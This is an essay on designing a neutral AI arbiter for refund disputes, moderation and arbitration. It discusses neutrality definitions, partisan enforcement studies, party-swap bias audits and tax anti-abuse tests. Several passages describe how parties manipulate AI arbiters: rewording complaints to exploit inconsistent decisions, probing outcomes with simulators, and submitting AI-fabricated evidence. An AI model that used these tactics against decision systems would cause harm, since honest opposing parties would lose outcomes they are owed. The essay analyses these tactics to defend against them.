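# How a neutral AI arbiter should handle parties who game its fairness rules

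## What a neutral arbiter promises and how the promise can be exploited

An arbiter decides between competing claims by applying rules. Judges, referees and officials who rank applicants for public housing are all arbiters. AI systems now do this kind of work too, either alone or with a person reviewing the result. A party is any person or organisation whose claim, content or request the arbiter decides.

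Parties accept decisions they dislike partly because the arbiter has promised not to favour anyone. A neutrality commitment is a stated promise to treat the parties alike in some specific way, such as applying the same rules to everybody or giving each side equal time to speak. Arbitration law commonly contains two such promises, equal treatment of the parties and a full opportunity for each to present its case. These can conflict, since a party with a complicated case may need longer than its opponent.

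By 2026, AI systems do most of this work where cases are many and small. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) examined 439 million content moderation decisions by eight very large platforms in Europe and found that the platforms enforced the vast majority automatically. Merchants and platform staff interviewed for *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) said that Chinese shopping platforms put refund claims through automated triage before a person reads them. AI has a more limited role in larger disputes. For instance, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* drafts awards that a human arbitrator then edits and issues.

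### Four kinds of decision

Arbitration is the clearest example of a neutral party deciding a dispute. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which administers intellectual property disputes, describes it as a procedure that the parties enter by agreement and that ends in a binding decision. After agreeing, neither party can withdraw alone. A mediator, by contrast, helps the parties reach a settlement but "is not a decision-maker", in WIPO's words, and either party can leave.

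Exploitation can do more harm in arbitration than in mediation because the victim cannot refuse the outcome. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compared language models with novice humans as mediators in a simulated dispute between a buyer and a seller, and gave both kinds of mediator access to what each party had said it wanted. A party who misstated its wishes might have steered the mediator's proposals, but the other party could still have refused them.

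An arbiter's third job is to allocate scarce goods, such as donor kidneys or subsidised flats, among claimants who have not accused each other of anything. When one claimant games the ranking, it harms the person who would otherwise have come next, who takes no part in the case and may never learn of it.

The fourth is enforcing rules of conduct, where the arbiter decides whether a post, listing or account breaks a rule and should be removed. Here the arbiter has very often written the rules as well, so a neutrality commitment is mostly a company's promise about rules it can rewrite. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the EU in the first half of 2025 applied the platforms' own terms of service, and hardly any responded to a report that something broke the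 law.

### Why the promise creates an opening

A neutrality commitment lets parties know in advance which facts will count and how the arbiter must respond to them. The purpose is to let honest parties plan and tell when the arbiter has broken its word. But the same knowledge is just as useful to someone who wants a result the rules were never meant to give. An arbiter that has promised to weigh every demand and review every complaint must respond, in ways the party can predict, even to absurd demands and repeated copies of a complaint that it could have dismissed without those promises.

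Suppose an arbiter shows it is even-handed by looking for the middle ground. A builder has left a defect that costs $2,000 to repair and offers that amount. The homeowner demands $6,000. Splitting the difference gives $4,000, so the builder pays twice the repair cost because they started with an honest figure.

Or suppose a platform promises to hide any post that attracts fifty complaints until a moderator checks it. Fifty admirers of a singer report a hostile review on a Friday evening, and the review is hidden for the weekend. They may not have lied, since they may really have found it offensive.

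Applicants can exploit the promise less openly by reorganising to fit a rule. Suppose a fund reserves its grants for firms with fewer than ten employees, and a firm of eighteen splits into two firms of nine. The fund's promise to apply the same threshold to everyone now helps the firm, because rejecting the two new firms would mean treating them worse than other applicants that meet the threshold.

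A party can exploit an arbiter's commitment to neutrality by accusing it of bias. For example, a party that loses three well-founded rulings in a row might claim that the losses prove the arbiter is against it. If the arbiter worries about its tally, it may decide the next close call in that party's favor to compensate, which is unfair to the opponent, who has not complained.

### Honest use, gaming and fraud

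A party can use the rules honestly and entirely out of self-interest. A buyer who studies the refund policy, photographs the fault from every side and appeals when she loses is using the policy as intended. Tax Journal's *The best way to tackle tax avoidance is to prevent it* reports a briefing in which HMRC, the UK tax authority, draws the same distinction between tax avoidance and tax planning, which means using reliefs for their intended purpose. An arbiter that treated persistence as a sign of bad faith would do a lot of harm. The European Commission says that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users in the EU appealed to them directly. A reversal does not prove that the first decision was wrong, but nuisance appeals are unlikely to explain some 50 million reversals.

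Gaming, or strategic exploitation, means using the rules to obtain a result their purpose does not support, whether or not this breaks their wording. Tax avoidance is a well-known parallel. The UK government's *No safe havens 2019* (2019) describes it as keeping to the letter of the law but not its spirit, often through contrived transactions that serve little purpose except the tax advantage. Shoppers can also game discounts through real purchases and returns. Zhang and colleagues heard of buyers who bundle goods until the order qualifies for a discount, then return most of them for a refund and keep the few they wanted at the lower price.

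Fraud is gaining a decision through false facts, identities or documents, and it breaks the rules outright. In ordinary speech, people often call it "gaming" too. In *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*, Rule (2017) recalls the "gameability" problems he met after eBay hired him in 2003 as its first full-time dispute resolution employee. His main example is sellers who completed a sale, kept the money and then reported the sale as cancelled to get their listing fee back. That is fraud, because the cancellation never took place. eBay dealt with it by asking the buyer to confirm the cancellation. Checking the facts is generally the right response to a lie, but it doesn't help with the shopper with the discount bundle, because her facts are all true. To object to her, the arbiter needs a view about what the discount was for.

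### A marketplace with 100,000 disputes a month

Suppose an AI arbiter decides 100,000 refund disputes a month between buyers and sellers on an online marketplace. Its rules are meant to refund buyers whose goods never came or did not match the listing, and to let sellers keep the money otherwise. The marketplace has promised that the arbiter will hear both sides before it decides and apply the same rules of evidence to buyers and sellers, and that the losing side may appeal once.

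The marketplace is invented but plausible. By Rule's account, eBay had more than 60 million disputes a year, from about 1% of purchases, with an average of $100 at stake. ABA Journal's *Tax boards use an online system to resolve disputes* reports that software alone resolved 90% of them. The imaginary arbiter's 100,000 disputes a month are a fiftieth of eBay's caseload, but at eBay's average its decisions would still move up to $10 million a month. eBay decided a dispute only after software had diagnosed the problem and helped the two sides negotiate. The imaginary arbiter likewise handles only disputes that negotiation has failed to settle.

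Buyers who game the refund rules want to keep the goods and get their money back. One platform worker told Zhang and colleagues that refund claims of up to 20 yuan, about three dollars, "are basically directly approved" without a return, and a merchant said the same of the first few requests from any normal account. A buyer who stays within the limit needs no argument. For larger claims, some buyers fabricate evidence. Interviewees described durians shown with AI-generated mould, and one doctored photograph used in claims against four shops at once. Other buyers threaten a bad review, or search a listing for a prohibited word, complain to the regulator and offer to withdraw the complaint for money. All 29 interviewees worked for sellers or platforms and none spoke as a buyer, so the study is good evidence that these tactics exist but not of how common they are. Rule reports the same kind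 of extortion on eBay years earlier. Car buyers who admitted that the vehicle was as described threatened negative feedback unless the seller added something extra, and sellers, who stood to lose more than a thousand dollars in later sales, usually gave in.

Sellers, unlike buyers, benefit from delay because they already have the money when the dispute begins. Rule saw that a seller accused of misdescribing an item had good reason to stonewall, and a promise to hear both sides lets such a seller do so respectably by asking for more time to answer. Sellers can also exploit equal rules of evidence. If both sides must support their account with a continuous video, a seller with a packing station complies every time, while the buyer has usually opened the parcel before suspecting that anything was wrong. Such rules can also disadvantage sellers, however. Merchants who sell fresh food told Zhang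 and colleagues that they couldn't prove what condition it arrived in. Finally, a seller with three hundred disputes a month learns what persuades the arbiter, whereas most buyers will deal with it only once or twice in their lives.

The single appeal gives both sides a reason to hold something back. An appeal that admitted no new material would be nearly useless, because what looks like faulty reasoning by the first reviewer is often a gap in the information that reviewer had, according to *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026), a paper on sellers' appeals against a platform's rulings. But if an appeal can include new documents, a party can save its best one until the opponent has no appeal left. eBay's appeals had a different weakness. eBay gave buyers a strike for failing to pay for an item, but automatically granted every buyer's first appeal against a strike. About 98% of appeals concerned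 a first strike, so staff had only a few thousand a year to read, but the arrangement depended on buyers not knowing about it.

The marketplace also cannot count on looking neutral. Users rarely saw eBay as impartial, since it set the fees, decided which listings to promote and suspended accounts. Rule had assumed they would trust it as a go-between because it was neither the buyer nor the seller. A seller who loses before the imaginary arbiter can accuse it of bias, and so can a losing buyer, who can point out that sellers pay the marketplace's commission.

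### What changes when the arbiter is an AI system

The first change is the number of disputes an arbiter can handle. At fifteen minutes a case, 100,000 disputes a month would occupy more than 150 people full time. Some platforms have recruited crowds of users as jurors instead, and *CyberJurors* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AI jurors for that job and a test set of 6,000 real cases. An AI arbiter can handle the volume, but this also helps people who exploit it. A trick that works on one human official stops working when she notices it or her shift ends. If a trick works on the marketplace's AI arbiter in only 1% of disputes, it decides 1,000 disputes a month, worth $100,000 at eBay's average.

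Consistency is supposed to be an AI arbiter's strong point, and the evidence for it is fairly good, with exceptions. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) tested language models on contested outcomes at Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and found them reliable and consistent in resolving disputes that had already arisen. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested more closely whether wording affects decisions. He had language models rewrite complaints by US bank customers in the styles of 36 kinds of writer, who varied in age, region, education and social status, with instructions to keep every fact. He then asked three AI systems to choose a remedy. The systems responded 49 to 387 times more strongly to changes in relevant facts than to changes in style, but two versions of the same complaint still received different decisions about money between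 2.6% and 6.3% of the time.

If those rates held in the marketplace, a different wording would have changed the result in 2,600 to 6,300 disputes a month. This estimate is rough because Priest's complaints were about financial products, where payouts were rare, and two of his three systems were small OpenAI models that are no longer current. Some of the rewrites also altered facts, although the instability persisted among those that two independent checkers had passed. A party can exploit an inconsistent arbiter by trying again with new wording. Making the arbiter consistent would not prevent gaming, because a party that learned what it responds to could use that knowledge in later disputes.

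Finding out what wins is much easier than it used to be. A human arbitrator will not give one side a private ruling on each of ten drafts. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched a Resolution Simulator, which gives a single party to a construction dispute a simulated decision based on the same reasoning that its AI Arbitrator uses. The Association offers it as an aid to strategy and settlement, and a party who learns early that it is going to lose may well settle and spare both sides the proceeding. A party could also use such a tool to compare several ways of telling its story. On the marketplace, a seller with three hundred disputes a month doesn't need a simulator, because it can vary its replies and record what wins. In Rule's experience, users began testing each new eBay process for weaknesses as soon as it went live.

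Parties have AI too. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied about 2.8 million civil cases in US federal courts and found that the share brought by plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before the release of ChatGPT to 16.94% after it. The share had been almost flat before the release, though the timing does not prove that ChatGPT caused the rise. Among complaints not written on a court form, those with signs of AI drafting cited more law. They did not win more often, and courts dismissed 61.1% of them, against 53.6% of the rest. So in these courts AI seems to have made claims easier to file but no better. However, human judges decided these cases, and Priest's results give some reason to think that the way a claim is written might influence a model more.

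## Deciding what to be neutral about, and answering charges of bias

An arbiter that promises to be "neutral" has not yet promised anything definite. One seller may take the word to mean that every seller must meet the same standard of proof. Another may take it to mean that foreign sellers should stop losing more often than domestic ones. Whoever runs the arbiter has to pick a commitment, and there are at least five candidates:

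- Same rules for all: if two cases match on every fact the rules mention, the arbiter decides them the same way.
- Indifference to identity: the decision stays the same when the parties' names, nationality, politics or status change and nothing else in the file does.
- Equal hearing: each side gets the same time, the same number of words or the same number of chances to reply.
- Equal results across groups: the arbiter sanctions the same share of each group, or finds in favour of the same share.
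- A midpoint between positions: the decision lies halfway between what the two sides ask for.

A rule can satisfy one of these standards and violate another, even when the two sound alike. A rule that makes every foreign seller pay a double deposit, without exception, satisfies "same rules for all" but violates indifference to identity. Equal results and the midpoint differ from the other standards because they constrain the outcome before anyone has looked at the evidence.

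### What "neutral" means in May's theorem

Voting theory has the most exact definition of neutrality. May (1952) proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets them out for a group of n people. Each person's vote vᵢ is 1 for the first option or −1 for the second, and a function f turns the list of votes into a decision of 1, −1 or, for a tie, 0.

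- Universal domain: f gives a decision for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: f(v₁, …, vₙ) = f(w₁, …, wₙ) whenever the w's are the same votes in a different order. It makes no difference who cast which vote.
- Neutrality: f(−v₁, …, −vₙ) = −f(v₁, …, vₙ). If everybody switches sides, the decision switches too, so neither option has a head start.
- Positive responsiveness: if the decision is 1 or 0, and some voters move to the first option while nobody moves away from it, the decision is then 1.

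Hansen (2009) goes through the short proof in a presentation of the same title. Suppose the votes are evenly split and f returns the first option. If every vote is reversed, neutrality requires f to return the second option. But the vote totals are unchanged, and anonymity lets f depend only on those totals, so it must return the first option again. To avoid this contradiction, f must return a tie when the votes are evenly split. Positive responsiveness then lets one extra vote break the tie, which gives majority rule.

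An arbiter weighs evidence instead of counting votes, so the theorem doesn't require it to decide by majority. But the theorem separates anonymity, which means treating persons alike, from neutrality, which means treating outcomes alike. The everyday word "neutral" covers both, and an arbiter can promise one without the other. Criminal courts, for example, give every defendant the same presumption of innocence, but that presumption favors acquittal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as an example of a breach of neutrality that may be justified. The imaginary marketplace might likewise leave the money with the seller unless the buyer shows a fault. A buyer who complains that this isn't neutral is right in May's sense, so the arbiter should acknowledge the default and defend it.

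Working systems break the other conditions too, sometimes on purpose. Community Notes, the programme through which users of X attach corrections to misleading posts, publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This deliberately violates anonymity, because the result depends on who gave which rating. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) showed that the system also violates positive responsiveness, as a side effect. A note needs a score of at least 0.40, and the score works roughly like an average, so a favourable but lukewarm rating can lower a borderline note's score below that threshold.

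### Why equal rules give unequal results

Suppose a marketplace has two groups of 1,000 sellers each, and 2% of group A and 8% of group B post fake listings. The same detector catches 90% of offenders and wrongly flags 1% of honest sellers in both groups, and the arbiter sanctions everyone the detector flags.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 20 | 80 |
| Offenders sanctioned | 18 | 72 |
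| Honest sellers sanctioned | 10 | 9 |
| All sellers sanctioned | 28 | 81 |
| An honest seller's risk of sanction | 1% | 1% |
| Share of sanctioned sellers who were honest | 36% | 11% |

A detector that treats everyone identically gives group B almost three times as many sanctions as group A. If the arbiter has also promised equal results, it can either cut group B's sanctions to 28 or raise group A's to 81. With the cut, 52 of group B's 80 offenders would escape sanction even if the arbiter chose the 28 perfectly, compared with eight before. With the increase, at least 51 of the 53 additional sanctions would fall on honest sellers, because only two offenders in group A have escaped so far. As long as the groups behave differently, the arbiter can equalise the totals only by treating the same conduct differently in each group.

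Group A also has a grievance. The last row of the table shows that more than a third of its sanctioned sellers did nothing wrong, compared with one in nine in group B. False alarms make up a larger share of sanctions in a group with few offenders. Both groups can therefore cite correct figures when they accuse this arbiter of bias.

### How parties exploit each promise

A promise of equal results rewards the group that breaks more rules. If sanctions are capped at 28 per group, an offender in group B faces at most a 35% risk of sanction, while an offender in group A still faces a 90% risk. Each new offender in group B lowers the risk for the others, and if their number doubles to 160, the risk falls to 17.5%. Offenders also have a reason to join whichever group has used up its quota, and some can, for example by registering as a seller in another country or putting a party slogan in a user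 profile.

Giving every side an equal hearing rewards people who invent a controversy. Suppose nearly all toxicologists consider a solvent unsafe, and an AI system that writes summaries for a public website has promised equal space to both sides of any disputed question. The solvent's maker gets no space while nobody disputes the finding, but gets half once it has paid for two reports and a spokesman. If the system divides the space equally among positions, the company can fund three institutes with slightly different objections, which together get three quarters. The promise is safer in a dispute between named parties, because a party can't create more of them. An arbiter can be obliged to hear each party fully without having to give every position equal weight.

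An arbiter's promise to disregard who the parties are should leave it free to consider what the same account has done before. If one buyer sends the same doctored photograph to four shops, an arbiter that ignores who filed the claims will treat them as four unrelated complaints.

If an arbiter promises to apply the same rules to everyone, it gives parties a reason to reorganise until they fit those rules, as the firm of eighteen employees did when it split into two firms of nine. It also leads each side to lobby, before the rules are set, for the one its opponents will find hardest to keep. Promising to settle at the midpoint rewards whoever opens with the more extreme demand.

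### Neutral toward persons and viewpoints, but not toward conduct

The failure of equal results suggests that the arbiter should make a narrower commitment, to ignore who the parties are and what they believe but respond to what they do.

1. The arbiter's rules exist to prevent particular harms, such as buyers paying for goods that never arrive.
2. Conduct causes those harms. A party's identity or opinions do not cause them by themselves.
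3. Parties can keep the rules without changing who they are or what they believe.
4. If the arbiter goes easier on the same conduct when one group does it, that group's victims get less protection and its members have less reason to stop.
5. So the arbiter should respond to the same conduct in the same way, whoever does it and whichever view it serves, and accept the unequal totals that result.

For refund fraud, all of this is hard to dispute. The fourth premise follows from the arithmetic of the two groups of sellers. The third premise is the weak one, and it is most likely to fail when the conduct is speech. A rule against "insulting the nation" is nominally about conduct, but some critics of the government couldn't obey it without giving up their opinions. One way to catch such rules is to ask how somebody with the opposite opinion would break each one. If nobody can think of a way, the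 rule is probably aimed at a viewpoint.

A more serious objection is that the definition of bad conduct may be partisan. Whoever decided that sharing unreliable news deserves a sanction may have chosen it because the other side does it more. The choice of rule does seem to affect who gets caught. Chang, Druckman and colleagues (2025), in *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, analysed how more than 13 million Twitter users shared some 1.3 million messages by members of the US Congress between 2009 and 2019. Liberals shared messages that a standard classifier rated as more toxic than those conservatives shared. So even if applied consistently, a rule against toxic posts might sanction more liberals, while a rule against unreliable news would, on the evidence below, sanction more conservatives.

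People also disagree along party lines about what counts as bad conduct. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* surveyed 3,057 people and found that Democrats were more likely to say they would block someone for posting false, nasty or hateful content, and Republicans for posting content they considered "woke". Atreja, Hemphill and Resnick (2022) asked a politically balanced panel what platforms should do about 368 news articles, and its members disagreed about many of them.

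I think the objection succeeds against anyone who says that consistent application is enough. 

This does not support equal results, though, because a quota would keep the disputed definition and also apply it unequally. A better response is to change who writes and applies the definition. The operator can settle the rule before anyone knows which side breaks it more, have people from both sides judge examples, and keep the heaviest sanctions for conduct that both sides condemn. Two studies of political enforcement had people from both sides judge examples, so their standards did not depend on one side's experts.

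### Two studies of unequal enforcement

*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study that Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and drew a random sample of 9,000, half of whom had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. The researchers recorded what each account had posted in the month before the election, then checked nine months later whether Twitter had suspended it. Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group (roughly 880 accounts) and 4.5% of the Biden group (roughly 200).

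To compare the groups' conduct, the researchers asked eight professional fact-checkers to rate the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, the 20 with the highest volume in each of three categories (mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news). A critic could call the fact-checkers partisan, so politically balanced groups of laypeople also rated the sites. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites. MIT Sloan reports that the difference remained when only Republican laypeople did the rating. The researchers found similar associations in seven other datasets covering 16 countries from 2016 to 2023.

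The study shows that unequal suspensions don't prove bias, but as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't show that Twitter was unbiased. They knew which accounts Twitter had suspended, but the study's design does not establish why. The nine months included the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, so some suspensions may have had little to do with unreliable news. The ratings also apply to whole sites, so an accurate article on a poorly rated site counted against whoever shared it. The closeness of the fourfold difference in links to the 4.4-fold difference in suspensions doesn't mean much either, since a fourfold difference in offending produced less than a threefold difference in sanctions in the example of the two groups of sellers. Finally, people who post election hashtags are not typical Americans.

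Community Notes allows a different check, because its users decide which posts are misleading. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, collected 218,382 English-language notes that users proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred each poster's party from the accounts the poster followed, using two established methods, and had a language model read the poster's posts when the methods disagreed or one was unavailable. They counted a post as misleading only if its note won the cross-party support needed for publication. This requirement excluded nearly all the notes on Joe Biden's posts, since users proposed 1,011 and only 13 were rated helpful.

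Of the 19,569 notes that passed, 69.8% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats. Users proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts, and those notes were about 1.5 times as likely to pass (10.4% against 6.8%), which together produce the 2.3 ratio. Partisan users could have produced the first difference by targeting their opponents, but if they had been filing weak notes against Republicans, those notes should have passed less often. Renault and colleagues also checked whether Republicans posted more, and found that Democrats did, in a random sample of 474,394 posts.

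The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The gap fell to 1.7 when the researchers used only one of their methods for inferring party, and the more-noted party's share of published notes ranged from 64% on economic posts to 82% on health. Statistical controls also can't recover the misleading posts that the study missed. Only about 9% of proposed notes passed, and a misleading post that the two sides kept arguing about would not have counted. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* found, from more than a year of data, that the model's reliance on consensus limits its effectiveness on polarising content. If one party's misleading posts more often divide raters, the study undercounts them.

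An arbiter can't work out the "right" ratio of sanctions once and check itself against it for ever, because both the system and the parties' conduct change. On Community Notes, AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes between September 2025 and March 2026, and their notes passed at twice the rate of human ones, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* checked politicians' links against a second, independent list of untrustworthy sites and found that the share of Republicans' links leading to such sites rose from 5.9% in 2016–2018 to 11.3% in 2020–2022, while the Democrats' share stayed below 1%.

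### What the underlying model brings with it

An operator who builds an arbiter on a commercial model also inherits the developer's choices about balance. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists "providing balanced perspectives on controversial topics" among the defaults that operators can turn off, for example to provide one-sided arguments for debate practice. This default covers how Claude discusses a topic, not how it should decide between two people's claims. The constitution's guidance on power is closer to an arbiter's problem because it is neutral about who is asking but firm about conduct. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and to judge legitimacy by the process used, the checks that apply and how openly people act.

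In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document around five core values, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Neutrality is not one of the five, but care includes following relevant professional norms, which for an arbiter would presumably include impartiality. Faithfulness to human intent is harder to apply, because the two parties to a dispute intend opposite things. Under the Spec, developers direct an application and users direct the model's work within it, so an operator needs to make clear that the parties are supplying evidence and do not direct the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that the five values often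 conflict, which is another reason for an operator to write down its own neutrality commitment and test whether the model follows it.

### Accusations of bias as a pressure tactic

An accusation of bias is easy to make, and outsiders can rarely check it. If the operator gives in on close calls, the other side's losses add up quickly. Suppose 5,000 of the marketplace's 100,000 monthly disputes could reasonably go either way. Sellers complain loudly, and the operator adjusts the arbiter until sellers win 60% of those disputes instead of 50%, which teaches buyers that complaining works. Each month, 500 buyers who would have won now lose, at a total cost of $50,000 if the average dispute is worth $100.

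Charges of bias put real pressure on platforms because platforms depend on looking fair. *Public support for misinformation interventions depends on perceived fairness, effectiveness, and intrusiveness* (2025) bases the conclusion in its title on a survey of 1,010 American social media users. Governments can add to the pressure. Fortune (2025) described AI companies adapting to US procurement rules and to bias complaints, which had become a business risk. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into whether platforms restrict users because of their speech or affiliations. Reason reports that JD Vance attributed disparities in moderation to political bias.

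Giving in to accusations of bias may not end them. Renault and colleagues say that Twitter and Meta moved from professional fact-checkers to community notes because of claims that the fact-checkers were biased against Republicans. On X, community notes still flagged Republicans more often than Democrats. When a complaint is based on unequal totals, a fairer procedure may not resolve it, because the totals can stay just as unequal if the groups behave differently.

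An operator can't tell from any of this whether a particular accuser is sincere, and shouldn't try to guess. Some accusations are true. In Priest's experiment, rewording a complaint sometimes changed the remedy, so AI systems can respond to details that shouldn't matter. Bias may also lie somewhere the accuser hasn't looked. One researcher's reply to the inquiry, in Tech Policy Press' *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship*, cites a test by the campaign group Global Witness in which feeds shown to new users leaned heavily towards content favouring the AfD, a German far-right party. An audit of suspensions would have missed that. The operator's best protection is to run the same checks on a fixed schedule and after any specific accusation, whoever makes it.

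Blind re-decision is one such check. The operator draws a random sample of past cases, removes names and other signs of group membership, and gives the files to reviewers who know neither the original decision nor which cases prompted the complaint. The sample must include people whom the arbiter left alone. In the earlier example, honest sellers in both groups ran the same 1% risk of being wrongly sanctioned, but 36% of group A's sanctions and 11% of group B's were mistakes. Reviewers who looked only at sanctioned sellers might therefore conclude that the detector was biased against group A. Successful appeals mislead in the same way, and also depend on which group appeals more. The sample must also be large, since 1,000 honest sellers yield only about ten false positives.

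The operator can then publish error rates by group next to the raw totals, showing the share of honest members the arbiter sanctioned and the share of offenders it missed. Readers can see from these whether groups sanctioned at different rates are also misjudged at different rates. The figures depend on the reviewers' judgment, however. If the reviewers share the arbiter's prejudice, or the rule itself is slanted, the error rates will look equal even if the groups are treated unequally.

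### A party-swap audit with numbers

A party-swap test checks May's anonymity condition by experiment. The auditor swaps the parties' identities, keeps the evidence the same and sees whether the decision changes. The auditor should swap only what the arbiter has promised to ignore. On the marketplace, swapping the roles of buyer and seller would make little sense, because their duties differ.

Suppose foreign sellers, who lose 58% of their disputes, accuse the marketplace's arbiter of favouring domestic sellers, who lose 47%. The auditor draws 1,000 past disputes at random and prepares two versions of each file, one with a domestic seller's name and address and one with a foreign seller's. The arbiter decides both versions without access to the earlier decision.

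The two decisions agree in 940 disputes. In 42, the seller wins under the domestic name and loses under the foreign one, and in 18 the reverse happens. Some of these 60 changes are noise, since a language model may decide the same file differently on a second run. The auditor can measure the noise by running unaltered files twice. Noise should change about as many decisions in one direction as in the other, so without bias the split would be near 30 to 30. Chance alone would produce a split at least as lopsided as 42 to 18 only about three times in a thousand.

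The foreign sellers are therefore right that the arbiter is biased, but the bias explains only part of their losses. A foreign name lowers a seller's chance of winning by (42 − 18) / 1,000, or 2.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. If 30,000 disputes a month involve foreign sellers, they wrongly lose about 720 of them, worth $72,000 at $100 each. The other 8.6 points of the gap come from something else in the files. Foreign sellers may send the wrong item more often, or the rules may require a courier's scan that many foreign couriers don't provide. A swap test can't detect that second problem because the arbiter applies the same rules to both versions of the file.

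The operator should hide sellers' names and addresses from the arbiter wherever the decision doesn't need them, repeat the audit, and reopen the disputes that foreign sellers lost but would have won under a domestic name. It should not try to make up for past bias by favouring foreign sellers in future close calls, because that would be unfair to buyers who had nothing to do with it.

If the split had been 31 to 29, the operator could have published that result as its answer, while noting that 1,000 disputes can't rule out a bias of about a point. It would also need to check that the swap had worked. A file that gives a seller a foreign address but keeps a domestic courier and local phrasing may still reveal who the seller is, or look odd enough to affect the decision by itself.

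Public tests of AI models' even-handedness have mostly concerned political conversation. In an Anthropic evaluation that Fortune reported in November 2025, the company's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, against 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Newer models have since replaced the leaders on that list. Even a current score would be weak evidence of whether a seller's address affects a refund, so an operator has to run the swap on its own cases.

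## Deciding whether a move is exploitation

An arbiter that judges parties only by their actions still has to distinguish gaming from honest use. To do this, it must compare each move with the rule's purpose. Courts have made this comparison in tax cases since at least the 1930s, and an arbiter can turn their tests into questions about a single move.

### Tests from tax law

In 1987 a German company, Emsland-Stärke, exported starch to Switzerland and collected export refunds, which the European Community paid on farm products that left its territory. The Swiss buyers sent the starch straight back into the Community, unaltered and by the same transport. Refunds were high enough, and import duties low enough, to make the round trip profitable. German customs demanded about 320,000 marks back, although the company had met every formal condition. The European Court of Justice, in *Emsland-Stärke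 GmbH v. Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas* (2000), ruled that an exporter loses the refund if the operation is an abuse, which has two parts:

- Objective: the party meets the formal conditions, but the outcome does not achieve the purpose of the rules.
- Subjective: the party intends to obtain an advantage by artificially creating the conditions for it.

The court left it to German judges to decide whether the company had that intention, and suggested collusion with the Swiss buyers as one way to prove it.

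The European Court of Justice adapted this test in *Halifax and Others* (2006), a case about value added tax (VAT), which businesses can reclaim on purchases they make for taxed sales. Halifax, a British bank, made mostly untaxed sales, so it could reclaim little of the VAT on new buildings. It passed the construction work through companies it controlled, which could reclaim all the VAT. The court held that transactions are an abuse only if they produce a tax advantage contrary to the purpose of the rules, despite formally complying with them, and objective factors show that this advantage was their essential aim. An activity that may have an explanation other than the tax advantage is not an abuse. The court also confirmed that a business may choose the cheaper of two ways to structure its affairs.

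Canada's general anti-avoidance rule, in section 245 of the Government of Canada's *Income Tax Act* (1985), has three steps:

1. Benefit: the transaction, or a series that includes it, would reduce, avoid or defer tax, increase a refund, or set up a figure that could do so later.
2. Avoidance transaction: the transaction counts as one unless it is reasonable to conclude that obtaining the benefit was not one of its main purposes.
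3. Abuse: it is reasonable to conclude that the transaction misuses particular provisions or abuses the provisions read as a whole.

If all three hold, the authorities deny the benefit. A serious lack of economic substance points towards abuse. The Act's examples include money that flows in a circle, as the starch did, and an expected tax benefit larger than the expected return from everything else.

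US courts developed the economic substance doctrine, and Congress wrote it into section 7701(o) of the tax code in 2010. Preng, Webber and Vasquez explain in *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* that the doctrine lets the government disregard a transaction that technically complies but has no meaningful economic purpose apart from saving tax. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, in both cases apart from federal income tax effects.

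Unlike the European and Canadian tests, those two American conditions do not mention the purpose of the rule. Taken alone, they could count against a homeowner who installs solar panels only to get a tax credit, even though the credit is meant to encourage people to install them. The result therefore depends heavily on deciding when the doctrine is relevant. An arbiter would do better to ask openly what the rule is for.

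### Where the tests differ on intent

| Test | Effect that counts against the party | Purpose that counts against the party |
|---|---|---|
| Emsland-Stärke | The outcome does not achieve the rules' purpose | Intention to gain by creating the conditions artificially |
| Halifax | The advantage is contrary to the rules' purpose | The advantage was the essential aim, judged from objective factors |
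| Canada since 2024 | Misuse or abuse of the provisions | The benefit was one of the main purposes |
| United States | No meaningful change in economic position | No substantial purpose apart from tax |

The European and Canadian tests require a finding in both columns. Under the American test, a finding in either is enough.

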